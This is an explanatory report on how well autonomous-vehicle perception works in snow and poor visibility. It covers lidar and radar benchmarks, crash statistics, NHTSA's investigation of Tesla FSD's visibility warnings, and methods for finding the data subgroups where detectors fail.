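For lidar, the size of the loss depends heavily on how researchers set up the test. In *ReaLiTy and LADS* (2026), Anand, Lohani and colleagues trained the same detector, PV-RCNN, on different sets of 4,000 scans and tested each version on real snowy scans from CADC. The version trained on clear scans from KITTI had an average precision of 6.8 for cars, 11.2 for pedestrians and 4.5 for trucks, compared with 47.9, 41.6 and 44.3 for the version trained on snowy CADC scans.

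The test scans were the same each time, so they must already have contained most of the information that the detector learned to use from snowy training. This is strong evidence that the signal was unfamiliar, but snow was not the only difference. KITTI was recorded in Germany with a 64-channel lidar, and CADC in Canada with a 32-channel lidar. The number of channels is probably not the main cause, because training on clear scans from nuScenes, which also used a 32-channel lidar, gave an even lower score for cars, 5.9. But the detector trained on CADC also had the advantage of learning from the same few streets that appear in the test.

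*Beyond the Snowflakes* reports that, unexpectedly, five detectors trained only on clear KITTI scans all became better at finding cars as snowfall grew heavier. It tested them on its extended WADS dataset, with scans sorted by the number of snow points they contained. Detectors given further training on CADC showed the same trend on that dataset, though less steadily.

Removing the snow points from the WADS scans raised average precision by 6.72% on average, so the falling snow was lowering precision, but the upward trend remained. This is probably because the cars returned more laser points in heavier snow, whereas their distance from the sensor showed no clear trend. Clean car paint behaves somewhat like a mirror, so a pulse that strikes it at an angle may bounce away from the lidar. Snow on the paint scatters light in all directions, including back to the lidar, and makes the car slightly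 bigger. The same researchers found both effects in a separate controlled study of clean and snow-covered vehicles. The ice in the TechWorks chamber weakened most echoes, but it came from sprayed water and was presumably much clearer than a coat of snow.

The finding covers only cars. The researchers don't yet know whether filtering also makes pedestrians easier to detect, and a pedestrian walking through a snowstorm collects less snow than a parked car. Filtering also made almost no difference on CADC, which has fewer snow points. A detector can apparently learn to ignore moderate clutter but may still need a filter in the heaviest snow. A detector that first groups points into small cubes, called voxels, did best, perhaps because one stray flake barely changes a cube.

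An earlier study by Sun and colleagues, discussed in *Beyond the Snowflakes*, found that vehicle detection fell by up to 50% in heavy snow. The study combined datasets from different lidars, so differences between the sensors may explain some of the drop. A single figure for how much snow reduces lidar accuracy would be misleading, because the effect depends on the sensor, the objects and whether the snow is in the air or on the cars.

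### Radar, lidar and cameras on the same roads

K-Radar allows a more direct comparison, because its car carried all three sensors. Leitgeb and colleagues list the average precision of 13 detectors for the class "sedan", in a strip of road 72 m long and about 13 m wide. Six of them are enough to show the pattern:

| Detector | Sensors | Normal weather | Fog | Sleet | Light snow | Heavy snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
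| Voxel-RCNN | Lidar | 81.8 | 48.8 | 46.9 | 54.8 | 37.2 |
| MixedFusion | Lidar and camera | 84.5 | 53.3 | 49.6 | 68.7 | 44.9 |
| RADE-Net | Radar | 66.3 | 82.1 | 69.4 | 63.9 | 68.9 |
| EchoFusion | Radar and camera | 51.5 | 55.0 | 14.2 | 53.4 | 40.2 |
| DPFT | Radar and camera | 55.7 | 63.1 | 51.6 | 50.5 | 50.5 |
| DinoRADE | Radar and camera | 72.8 | 69.7 | 58.4 | 70.4 | 65.0 |

Comparisons within a column are the most reliable, because every detector is tested on the same scenes. The lidar detector scores 15 points higher than the radar detector in normal weather but 32 points lower in heavy snow. Comparisons across a row are less reliable, because traffic and distances differ between weather conditions. Leitgeb and colleagues attribute radar's higher scores in bad weather to these differences, since fog does not make radar work better.

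The K-Radar training data include bad weather, so unfamiliar conditions are a less likely explanation for the lidar detector's low score in heavy snow than they were for PV-RCNN's score on CADC. The lidar probably lost some of its signal. Snow on its housing could explain why the result differs so much from *Beyond the Snowflakes*, but the count of blocked frames covers only the camera.

DinoRADE's scores for other classes show how unevenly even a dataset made for bad weather covers them. It scored 51 for pedestrians in fog and about 1 in normal weather, but pedestrians made up 24% of the labelled objects in the foggy training scenes and only 1.6% in the normal-weather scenes, which were also more complicated. The rainy training scenes contained almost no pedestrians, and the score for pedestrians in rain was zero. For buses and trucks, the score was 77 in heavy snow and 47 in normal weather,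 the reverse of what Mahin and colleagues found for camera-only detectors with no snow in their training data.

### Whether large pretrained vision models close the gap

DinoRADE also tests large pretrained vision models, which learn general visual features from huge image collections before anyone adapts them to a task. It combines radar with camera features from DINOv3, which learned from 1.7 billion images. In tests by Leitgeb and colleagues, the system scored 61.7 for sedans over all weather with radar alone, 68.4 with radar and camera features from ResNet50, a much older image network, and 71.4 with radar and DINOv3. Most of the gain over radar alone therefore came from adding a camera, and DINOv3 contributed about 3 points. The researchers did not break this comparison down by weather, so it is unclear how much of the gain came in snow.

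RADE-Net, an earlier radar-only detector from the same team, beat DinoRADE in fog, sleet and heavy snow. DinoRADE has a learned gate that sets the balance between camera-refined and radar-only features for each part of the scene, so in principle it can use radar alone where the lens is blocked. The gate evidently didn't recover all of radar's advantage, though the two systems also differ in other ways.

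Large pretrained models should help most with unfamiliar signals, since a billion images probably include some buses in snow. But Bersch and colleagues found that an unusual background can still mislead them. The gap has narrowed a little on average, but neither result shows that it has closed for heavy snow. Pretraining also can't recover visual information that never reached the lens.

### Real and simulated test weather

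A great advantage of testing with simulated weather is that the rest of the scene stays the same. If a detector finds a bus in the original image but misses it in the altered one, the alteration caused the failure. Real clear and snowy recordings always differ in other ways, and even the matched pairs of Tang and colleagues come from similar roads, not identical scenes.

Simulated snow can differ from real snow, though. *Beyond the Snowflakes* reports that physics-based lidar simulations usually find that detection gets steadily worse as snowfall increases. They model flakes in the air but not the snow that settles on cars, which seems to have raised the scores in the real scans. A simulator that adds only flakes also leaves out ice on the sensor, which did more damage than the flakes in Minnesota. Tests with such a simulator could therefore underestimate how well a lidar detects parked cars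 and overestimate how well it works in its second hour of freezing snow.

Tests on artificially damaged images can also exaggerate how much a remedy will help in real snow. Michaelis and colleagues added copies of the training images in the style of random paintings, so that the detector would rely less on texture. This raised average precision on the corrupted Cityscapes images from 12.2 to 17.2, a gain of 41%, but on real snow only from 23.6 to 24.2, a gain of under 3%. The researchers stress that the method improved results under both artificial and real conditions. The gains differed partly because the real snow was milder and left less to repair, and because most of the 15 corruptions weren't weather.

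### Cameras alone, or lidar and radar too?

Developers disagree about which sensors a self-driving car needs. Waymo (2019) argues for several kinds, so that radar and lidar are available when something impairs the camera's view. Koopman told Hawkins that a car with multiple sensors will perform better in winter, because radar helps when blowing snow badly impairs the cameras. He expected camera-only systems such as Tesla's to do worse.

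Tesla stopped fitting radar to most of its new North American cars in 2021 and doesn't use lidar in the cars it sells. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, argued in 2025 that when radar or lidar disagrees with the cameras, the car has to choose which to rely on, and that this ambiguity makes driving less safe. Tesla's case also rests on cost and scale. Every extra sensor adds parts, wiring and calibration to each car, while cameras are cheap enough to put in millions of customers' cars, which can then supply far more driving data than a small fleet of robotaxis.

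The K-Radar results partly support the argument about conflict. EchoFusion, which combines radar and camera, scored only 14.2 in sleet, while the weaker of the two radar-only detectors with sleet results scored 41.5. Adding a sensor can evidently make a system worse if the system can't detect when to ignore it. *ObsDriveBench* notes that researchers have hardly studied how inconsistent sensor data affect a car's later reasoning and decisions. In K-Radar, however, the camera was the sensor most likely to be at fault, so removing the radar would end the disagreement but leave the car with only a camera blocked by bad weather.

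Cost is a stronger argument against lidar than against radar. Leitgeb and colleagues, some of whom work for the chipmaker Infineon, call lidar hardware expensive and list low cost as one advantage of combining radar with cameras.

The argument for collecting data from a large fleet is strongest for unfamiliar signals. Private owners drive through the winter in cities such as Minneapolis and Oslo, so their cars can record the buses, ploughs and half-covered signs that Waymo has to make special trips to find. Someone still has to select and label those recordings. Radar has a clear advantage in whiteouts because it still receives an echo when the camera image is blank, whereas more camera recordings won't reveal what was behind the snow.

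Adding sensors doesn't guarantee that one of them will work in a snowstorm, because snow can coat every housing on the car within the same few minutes. If three sensors each failed 1% of the time for unrelated reasons, all three would fail together one time in a million, but a shared cause such as snow makes that more likely. The benefit of extra sensors depends partly on heaters, wipers and sensor placement. Tesla's main forward cameras sit behind the windscreen, which the wipers can clear, so K-Radar's rate of blocked frames may not apply to them.

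None of the 13 detectors in the K-Radar comparison uses cameras alone, and none has nearly as much training data as Tesla, so the comparison doesn't show how well a Tesla detects objects in snow. The evidence still favours combining radar with cameras for heavy snow and fog, provided that the system can recognise a blocked sensor and ignore it. The case for lidar in falling snow is less certain, given its low scores on K-Radar. Recognising a blocked view is even more important for a camera-only car, because it has no other kind of sensor to fall back on. A federal investigation is examining, among other questions, whether Tesla's software does this reliably.

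## What harm follows when a car misses a vehicle in poor visibility?

Human drivers in the United States have about 6 million crashes a year, and about 12% of those happen in bad weather. The Federal Highway Administration's page *How Do Weather Events Affect Roads?* breaks that share down by type of weather. The figures are yearly averages for 2019 to 2023, and the last column can be calculated from the other two.

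| Weather at the time | Crashes | Deaths | Deaths per 1,000 crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain or mist | 574,000 | 2,810 | 5 |
| Snow, sleet, hail or freezing rain | about 132,000 | 407 | 3 |
| Fog, smoke, dust or blowing snow | 33,000 | 488 | 15 |
| Severe crosswinds | 5,900 | 65 | 11 |

The crash figure for snow is a correction of the number FHWA published, 219,942. That number would be 30% of all weather-related crashes, but FHWA gives snow's share as 18%. Subtracting the other three rows from the total leaves about 132,000, which is consistent with the 18% share.

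Crashes in fog and other low visibility are rare, but their death rate is about twice the national average of 7 deaths per 1,000 crashes. Speed is one likely reason. FHWA reports that freeway traffic slows by 5 to 40% in heavy snow but only by 10 to 12% in low visibility, so drivers seem to slow down more for slippery roads than for poor visibility.

These crash counts don't show how risky it is to drive in snow, because they leave out exposure, the amount people drive in each kind of weather. Snow and other freezing precipitation accompany 2% of all crashes. If 2% of all miles are also driven in such weather, the risk per mile is the same as in other weather, and if only 1% are, the risk is about double. FHWA gives no mileage by weather, but it reports that heavy snow cuts freeway traffic by 30 to 44%. If a freeway has ten crashes on a clear day and ten on a snowy day with 40% fewer cars,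 the risk per car is two thirds higher on the snowy day.

The table also leaves out crashes on snow that has already fallen, unless the weather was still bad. An older page, FHWA's *Road Weather Management Program*, put deaths on snowy, slushy or icy pavement at over 1,300 a year and deaths during snowfall or sleet at nearly 900, with some crashes in both groups. Neither page separates drivers who failed to see another vehicle from those who saw it and slid into it.

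### From a late detection to a collision

Most perception errors do no harm. If a detector labels a bus "snowplow" but draws the box in the right place, the car still has a large object to brake for. The wrong label matters when the car should respond differently to the two vehicles, as when a school bus has stopped to let children cross. Missing the bus in a single frame is usually harmless too, because the software can carry the object over from the previous frame and the next frame arrives a fraction of a second later.

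Misses become dangerous when they persist, because the car then brakes late or not at all. If a detector missed a bus in 40% of frames and the misses were independent, it would miss ten frames in a row about one time in 10,000. In fog or on a white road, long runs of misses are more likely, because whatever hid the bus in one frame is still there in the next.

How much a delay matters depends on the road. A car travelling at speed v, with a delay t between detection and braking, stops in a distance of

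d = v·t + v² / (2μg)

where μ is the friction between tyres and road and g is 9.81 m/s². Take a car at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) that needs half a second to start braking, and assume a friction of 0.7 on dry road and 0.2 on packed snow. Real values vary with the tyres, the temperature and the snow. The car needs 10 + 29 = 39 m to stop on the dry road and 10 + 102 = 112 m on snow.

Now put a stationary truck in its lane, which the detector ought to find from 120 m away:

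| Detection delay | Distance left | Dry road | Packed snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 120 m | Stops with 81 m to spare | Stops with 8 m to spare |
| 1 second | 100 m | Stops with 61 m to spare | Hits the truck at 25 km/h |
| 2 seconds | 80 m | Stops with 41 m to spare | Hits at 40 km/h |
| 3 seconds | 60 m | Stops with 21 m to spare | Hits at 51 km/h |
| 4 seconds | 40 m | Stops with 1 m to spare | Hits at 60 km/h |

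Each second of delay uses up 20 m on either surface, but the car starts with much less room to spare on snow. On the dry road it can react four seconds late without a collision, although a five-second delay would mean hitting the truck at 58 km/h. On snow it can react only 0.4 seconds late.

Bad weather often shortens detection distance and lengthens stopping distance at the same time. The lidar in the earlier fog example could not detect a dark car more than about 85 m away. A self-driving car travelling at 72 km/h could easily stop within that distance on a dry road, but on snow it would hit the dark car at 37 km/h even if its software reacted immediately to the first usable echo.

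Slowing down offsets the longer stopping distance on snow. According to FHWA, traffic on main city roads with signals slows by 30 to 40% when the pavement is snowy or slushy. A 40% cut, from 72 to 43 km/h, shortens the stopping distance on snow to 43 m, close to the dry-road distance. A self-driving car can also slow down, but only if its software detects that the road is slippery or that its sensors have lost range.

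### Tesla's crashes in glare, fog and dust

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator for vehicle safety, has long been investigating that ability to notice in Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD). FSD steers, accelerates and brakes using cameras alone while a human driver supervises.

NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) describes four crashes in which a Tesla with FSD switched on entered an area of sun glare, fog or airborne dust. In one, the car struck and killed a pedestrian, and in another someone was hurt. Tesla had reported all four under a standing federal order on crashes involving driver assistance or automated driving. NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE24031, on 17 October 2024, covering an estimated 2.4 million cars.

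By the time the first stage of the investigation ended, on 18 March 2026, the count had reached nine crashes, with one death and one injury. NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002 (*FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2026). The analysis covers 3,203,754 cars, and NHTSA is examining six more recent incidents that may be related. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* explains that an engineering analysis is the last step before the agency either closes a case or presses for a recall, and usually takes up to 18 months.

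NHTSA narrowed the alleged defect during its investigation. Its *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024) broadly covered FSD's ability to detect and respond to what was on the road in poor visibility. The engineering analysis concentrates on the degradation detection system, the software meant to detect when camera visibility is too poor and warn the driver. Tesla introduced that system in mid-2021, when it began to drop radar. Tesla could in principle correct this narrower defect with earlier warnings, without making the cameras work through fog or changing the object detector.

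NHTSA found that in the crashes it had reviewed, the system either did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras or gave no alert until immediately before impact. An alert that late is nearly useless because the driver has too little distance to stop. If a driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, a car at 72 km/h travels 30 m before braking and needs 59 m in total to stop, even on a dry road. A warning one second before impact leaves only 20 m.

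In Tesla's answers, NHTSA found additional crashes in similar surroundings, again with a late alert or none. In each, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or had never detected it, which makes this the finding closest to the missed bus in the snow. NHTSA doesn't say how many of these crashes there were or make clear whether any are among the nine. Electrek applies the finding to all the crashes under review, but NHTSA's wording applies it only to the additional ones.

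### Tesla's repairs

The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla reported it to NHTSA seven months later, on 27 June 2024, and began work on an update to the degradation detection system the next day. Tesla estimated that the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had already had it, which does not mean it would have prevented them. By that estimate, the update would probably have made no difference in the other six. When NHTSA opened the engineering analysis, it extended its concern to the system "both as originally deployed and later updated". The agency did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it.

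Tesla had tried to improve the detector itself about a year before the fatal crash. Tesla Oracle's *Tesla owners test FSD Beta 10.69.25 during the cold Christmas holidays* reproduces Tesla's release notes from late 2022, which say the company retrained its object detection network on new automatically labelled data, with special emphasis on low visibility. The later crash shows that a developer can work specifically on a rare condition and still have serious failures in it. It doesn't show that the retraining failed, because retraining may have prevented other crashes that nobody can count.

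The same release switched the network to "photon count" video, which uses the camera's raw light measurements instead of a processed picture. On an earnings call in April 2025, Tesla called direct photon counting a breakthrough that eliminates the loss of performance in glare. Raw measurements can keep detail that image processing discards, but not detail lost to overexposure, so the claim depends on which kind of loss causes the problem. NHTSA has asked for the test results.

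The number of crashes is uncertain. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its internal data and labelling kept it from identifying and analysing crashes with FSD uniformly, and the agency believes this may have led to under-reporting for part of the period. As with driving datasets without weather labels, a search for crashes in fog will miss any that were not labelled as foggy.

### What NHTSA asked in July 2026

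NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter dated 2 July, asks Tesla 24 questions. Several treat the degradation detector as a trained classifier. For two versions of it, which Tesla calls Legacy Vision Failsafe and Vision Failsafe Ranker, the agency asks for the size of the training, validation and test sets, the number of examples with fog, glare and airborne dust, and the counts of correct and false alarms. These are the right questions because a classifier meant to recognise fog can itself have been trained on too few examples of fog.

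Setting the detector's threshold also involves a tradeoff. A sensitive detector would warn the driver every time the sun was low, and drivers would learn to ignore it, while a less sensitive one would warn late. NHTSA asks about every change Tesla has made since April 2023 to reduce false detections and needless braking in poor visibility, and whether any of them led to more missed detections.

Tesla also made the warning less conspicuous in 2024, changing the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removing the chime. NHTSA has asked for the studies behind that decision. It has also asked how Tesla defines "regressions", a measure that appears often in Tesla's internal documents on degradation detection.

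The press paid most attention to the fourth question, about an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". NHTSA thinks the document bears on how well Tesla understood the limits of a camera-only system. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) argues that it almost certainly contains an analysis in which radar detects what cameras miss. Such an analysis would matter for the dispute over sensors, but the document's contents aren't public, and its title is weak evidence of what it contains.

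Tesla holds that the driver remains responsible. Its *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) states that FSD requires active supervision and does not make the car autonomous. In a separate federal investigation into FSD's traffic violations, Tesla has likewise argued that it repeatedly tells drivers to be ready to intervene at all times, according to FIPA's *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech*, a news report on a Canadian privacy group's site. Tesla's position has some merit, because fog and low sun are visible through the windscreen and an attentive driver can notice them without a chime.

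A driver who sees the fog doesn't know how well the cameras are working in it. NHTSA writes that the drivers in the nine crashes may have been unaware that conditions had impaired FSD, or that they had to step in. Tesla's publicity has also suggested that FSD can handle poor visibility. In its July letter, NHTSA lists 15 public statements by the company and Musk, including "FSD Supervised can drive in whiteout conditions", and asks whether each implies more capability than the system has.

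Tesla's answers were due on 12 August. NHTSA extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of them, including those on "Radar Saves Us", regressions, the individual crashes and the false-detection trade-off (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026). *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？* (2026), published in the Sina Finance column 试驾备忘录 on 5 December 2026, still described the investigation as under way and mentioned no recall. The article was AI-generated from public information, so it is weak evidence of the investigation's current state. Eighteen months from the upgrade is September 2027.

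### Snow, and cars without a driver

NHTSA names glare, fog and dust as the conditions in the nine crashes, but not snow. Its definition of reduced visibility includes falling snow, because it covers anything in the air that the car cannot clear and that keeps the system from classifying objects properly. It excludes a snow-covered road under a clear sky, where a shortcut is most likely to mislead a classifier. A degradation detector would not be expected to give a warning there, because nothing blocks the cameras' view.

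Cold weather may cause a related fault. Electrek reports that condensation can form between a Tesla camera's lens and its cover, particularly in cold or humid conditions, and that the system sometimes fails to detect it, but gives no figures. Teslarati, a site friendly to the company, however, collected owners' videos from late 2025, including one of a snowstorm in Ontario, and concluded that recent versions of FSD handle snow-covered roads with relative ease. Videos like these show that the system can drive in snow, but not how often it fails, since a fault that caused one crash in 100,000 miles would be absent from nearly all of them.

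Nine crashes don't give a crash rate either. NHTSA has asked Tesla for monthly mileage by driving mode and model, but not by weather, so even a complete answer wouldn't show how many miles were driven in fog. Crashes under human supervision also don't directly show how robotaxis would perform. A human driver may prevent a collision that a driverless car would have had, or may trust the system too much and let it drive into fog at a speed that a robotaxi's software would not allow.

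The safety record of robotaxis so far comes almost entirely from roads without snow. By October 2025, Waymo had reported only tens of thousands of miles in snow. US drivers have roughly two reported crashes per million miles, which works out to 0.1 expected crashes over 50,000 miles. Even if snow made crashes five times as likely, the expected number would be 0.5. A driverless fleet could therefore be much worse than human drivers in snow and still cover that distance without a crash. Waymo has since driven through another winter, but comparing it with human drivers in snow would require separate counts of its crashes and miles in those conditions.

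## How are the failing subgroups found?

Keeping separate counts for each kind of weather also shows where a perception model is weak. A developer tags every test image with its weather, time of day and place, then measures accuracy tag by tag. Researchers call a subgroup cut out of the data in this way a slice. A slice counts as failing if

accuracy on the whole class − accuracy on the slice > τ,

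where τ is the smallest gap the developer cares about. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, set it at 20 percentage points. The images must be ones the model has not trained on. Deep networks usually fit their training data almost perfectly, as *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) points out, so the mistakes left there reveal little.

People used to have to look at every image to tag it. Vision-language models now do much of the tagging, as with the weather tags for NVIDIA's dataset. But the number of slices grows quickly when developers combine tags. In *GH-ESD*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran HiBug2, a tool that tags each object and looks for combinations of tags that go with errors. It returned 183 slices with one tag, 713 with two and 2,770 with three. Only 36% of them matched any failure pattern that human experts had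 defined, even under a loose criterion. Testing so many slices also produces false alarms. Even if a model had no weak slices, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would flag about 180 of the 3,666.

### Subgroups that nobody named

Tags reveal only the failures that someone thought to look for. In the best-known example of a failure found another way, *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a model that detects collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewed its mistakes and noticed that many of the missed patients had no chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition, so the model had probably learned to detect the tube.

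Oakden-Rayner and colleagues scored the model by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random patient with a collapsed lung above a random patient without one. The AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for patients with chest drains and 0.77 for those without. The overall score looked good because 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had drains. But the untreated patients, who have no drains, are the ones in danger, and the label "collapsed lung" did not distinguish them from treated patients. They call this problem hidden stratification.

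A "snow" tag can hide similar differences because it covers both white roads and falling snow. Schmidt and colleagues criticise hand-written lists of driving scenarios because they require exact assumptions about an open world. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) reports the same difficulty in medical imaging, where failures do not always match the metadata developers have.

One way to find failing subgroups is to label finer subclasses in advance. Doing this for hip X-rays revealed that a model detected 98.1% of 643 fractures but only 90.0% of the 38 subtle ones. The method works only if the right subclass is among those labeled. Reviewing the model's errors by eye, which exposed the chest drain problem, doesn't require choosing subclasses in advance, but the reviewer has to spot the pattern and can easily miss a very rare one.

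Software can also group the images automatically. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried a simple clustering method on the images of collapsed lungs. A drain was visible in 17% of the images in the cluster with many errors and 84% of those in the cluster with few errors, so a person comparing the two would probably have noticed the difference. On X-rays of arms and legs, the same method barely separated the known subclasses.

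### Grouping the errors

Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, developed a more elaborate version. Domino first uses CLIP to turn each test image into an embedding, so that similar pictures lie close together. It then divides the images into slices. The probability that an image belongs to slice j is proportional to

P(j) · P(z | j) · P(y | j)^γ · P(ŷ | j)^γ

where z is the embedding, y the correct label and ŷ the label the model gave. If γ is zero, Domino groups pictures by appearance alone. A larger γ gives more weight to the kind of mistake, so that school buses labelled "snowplow" on white streets can end up in one slice.

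Finally, Domino describes the slice in words. CLIP embeds text and images in the same space, so Domino takes the average of the slice, subtracts the average of the class and finds the phrase that best matches the difference. Subtracting "bus" from "bus in snow" should leave something close to "snow".

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on 1,235 cases in which they already knew the weak slice, using photographs, medical images and recordings of brain activity. Domino found the slice in 36% of the cases, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. On photographs, it did well when the subclass was rare or badly labelled. When a misleading correlation had caused the errors, it did worse than sorting the images by correct label and predicted label. Mistaking a bus in snow for a snowplow is an error of that kind, so a developer might do as well by looking at every bus that the model labelled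 a snowplow.

In *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space*, Jain, Lawrence and colleagues (2022) train one linear classifier per class on CLIP embeddings. For buses, for example, it separates the images the model got right from those it got wrong. The direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary is the failure direction, and the images farthest along it should be the hardest.

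To test the method, researchers trained a model to judge age from portraits in which most of the old people were men and most of the young people were women. Old women and young men made up 33% of the dataset but 89% of the images that the method flagged as errors. In another test, they made one subclass scarce in each of 20 classes, such as beavers among aquatic mammals, and the method's top caption named the scarce subclass in 16 of the 20. The method picked each caption from a list of only that class's subclasses, which is easier than describing an unknown failure. A single direction may also combine two separate problems, such as buses in snow and buses at night.

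Both methods treat an image as a whole, but a street scene may contain 30 objects of which the detector misses one. *VISLIX* (Yan, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) therefore embeds each detected or missed object separately, together with a surrounding area twice its size. It clusters the errors, and language models write an explanation of each cluster. For a car detector trained on everyday photographs, it found 13 groups of errors, including errors at airports and motorcycles mistaken for cars.

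Most of these methods show where a model fails but not why. *CB-SLICE* (2026) addresses this by searching among the concepts the model uses to make its predictions, so the explanation relates directly to the prediction. It requires a network built around named concepts, and ordinary detectors aren't built this way.

### Mining a fleet's recordings

All of these searches need labelled test images. A fleet records far more than anyone can label, so engineers have to pick out the unusual objects before a person looks at them. Jiang, Najibi and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Intra-class Long-tail in 3D Detection via Rare Example Mining*, describe how a team at Waymo did this within the single class "vehicle", which covers both hatchbacks and flatbed trailers:

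1. They trained a lidar detector on a labelled tenth of the training scenes in the Waymo Open Dataset.
2. They ran it on the other nine tenths, treated as unlabelled, and saved a list of features for every object it found.
3. They trained a second network, a normalizing flow, to estimate how common each set of features x is. An object's rareness score is −log p(x), so the less common its features, the higher the score.
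4. They sent the highest-scoring objects for labelling, one whole track at a time. A track follows one object through a recording.

The team wanted rare objects rather than merely hard ones. A car far away behind a hedge is hard because the lidar gets few points from it, and labelling more such cars won't add the missing points (aleatoric uncertainty). A flatbed trailer at close range is rare, and more examples should help (epistemic uncertainty).

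A second score makes the difference explicit. The team trained five copies of the detector from different random starting points and measured how much their confidence in each object varied. Disagreement alone picks out both rare and hard objects, so they then discarded every object with 200 lidar points or fewer, or at a distance of 50 m or more. To compare the methods, they selected 1,268 tracks with each and counted the vehicles longer than 7 m, as a stand-in for rare ones:

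| How the tracks were chosen | Share of large vehicles |
|---|---|
| At random | 2.6% |
| Disagreement among five detectors | 13.7% |
| Disagreement, hard objects removed | 24.6% |
| Rareness score | 30.6% |
| Rareness score, hard objects removed | 31.9% |

Random selection would find about 33 large vehicles, and the best method about 404. Removing the hard objects nearly doubled the yield of the disagreement method but added little to that of the rareness score, evidently because few of its picks were hard objects to begin with. Rare objects are not always useful, since the rarest included truck loading ramps and bounding boxes that a labeller had drawn wrongly.

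The method could also find unfamiliar weather. The flow network gave lower probabilities to vehicles recorded in Kirkland, Washington, mostly in rain, although the location had changed as well as the weather. In heavy snow, the method may miss a rare object such as a bus, because an object that goes completely undetected never gets a rareness score. Using five detectors helps somewhat, because a bus that only one of them finds produces strong disagreement. But if snow has thinned out the lidar echoes, the 200-point rule could still discard the bus, even when the camera has a clear view.

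*VLMine* (2024) instead searches by description. A vision-language model describes the camera image, a language model reduces the description to keywords, and uncommon keywords mark the scene as a candidate for labelling. This could find a half-buried stop sign whose shape is ordinary. *VLMine* also evaluates on the Waymo data, using vehicle length and pedestrian height as measures of rarity, which it describes as far from ideal.

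Weather can make a whole scene unusual even if every object in it is ordinary. Schmidt and colleagues compare the features of an entire image with those of the training images and flag the image if its nearest neighbours are far away. They built a foggy version of Lost and Found, a dataset of obstacles on the road, to test combinations of strange objects and strange weather.

Such alarms can miss subtle changes in how a camera takes an image, according to *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026). Clustering can miss them too. Networks learn to ignore variation that seems irrelevant to their task, so their embeddings may not separate the affected images from the rest. For example, both methods could miss a thin film of road salt on the lens.

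### Changing one thing in the picture

A classifier may repeatedly miss buses in snow for some reason other than the snow. To check whether the snow is the cause, a developer can change only the snow, as with simulated weather. Researchers call this a counterfactual test.

Santurkar and colleagues automated such tests for ordinary photographs. A segmentation model outlines one concept, such as grass, in every image that contains it, and a second program repaints only that area in another texture. The drop in accuracy measures how much the classifier depends on the concept. When they changed the grass, accuracy on "croquet ball" fell by 25% while accuracy on "collie" stayed the same, so the classifier apparently relies on grass to recognise croquet balls but not collies.

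The choice of new texture affects how much accuracy drops. Giving plants a floral pattern lowered accuracy on "damselfly" 15% more than making them snowy did, so part of any drop may come from the strangeness of the new texture rather than the loss of the old one. A developer who suspects that a classifier mistakes buses for snowplows when the road is white should also try repainting the sky or a wall white. If only repainting the road changes the answer, the classifier is using the road as a shortcut.

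Someone still has to choose the concept, and the segmentation model has to be able to outline it. Jain and colleagues partly avoid this by passing their failure direction to an image generator, which can draw increasingly hard versions of a class without anyone naming what makes them hard. Bersch and colleagues applied the same basic idea to newer models in their cut-and-paste experiment. None of these tests used a driving detector, so they show how to look for a road shortcut but not how common it is in cars.

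### Children, skin tone and unusual vehicles

Researchers have found large gaps in detection rates for some groups of pedestrians and small or inconsistent gaps for others. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023) tested eight pedestrian detectors and found that their miss rate was about 20 percentage points higher for children than for adults. In a comparison by time of day, the gap was 22 points in daylight and 25 at night.

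Size is a likely reason for the gap, since a child covers fewer pixels than an adult at the same distance. A developer could check by comparing children with adults who appear equally small in the image. If the gap disappears, a sharper camera might help more than extra photographs of children. If it remains, the training data probably contain too few children.

The evidence on skin tone is mixed. Yan and colleagues cite earlier work as a sign that it may affect pedestrian detection, whereas *Bias Behind the Wheel* found an average gap of only 0.44 points between people with light and dark skin across eight detectors. None of the four detectors built for pedestrians had a significant gap, but three of the four general object detectors had significant gaps of 2.2 to 3.9 points. The average gap also grew from 0.15 points by day to 3.16 at night. A developer who tested only in daylight, or looked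 only at the average across detectors, would miss these differences.

The study groups pedestrians by gender, age and skin tone, so it gives no miss rate for wheelchair users. Wheelchair users are a hidden subgroup of "pedestrian", much as collapsed lungs without a chest drain were a hidden subgroup of "collapsed lung". Someone would have to label the wheelchair users before their miss rate could be measured.

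Jiang and colleagues found that the detector still did much worse on longer vehicles when it was trained on every label in the dataset. Its average precision was 90.0 for vehicles between 3 and 7 m long and 60.2 for longer ones. Recall also fell steadily as the rareness score rose.

Padmanaban and Feng (2026), in *An Open-Source Two-Stage Computer Vision Pipeline for Fine-Grained Vehicle Classification*, found no such simple relation. They classified vehicles passing a bicycle lane in Ann Arbor, Michigan, into six body types and scored each type by F1, which combines precision and recall. Minivans scored lowest, at 0.91, although the training set had 510 pictures of them and only 92 of large vans and 86 of commercial trucks. But only 52 of the 3,805 test vehicles were large vans and 10 were commercial trucks, and some training pictures came from the same footage as the test.

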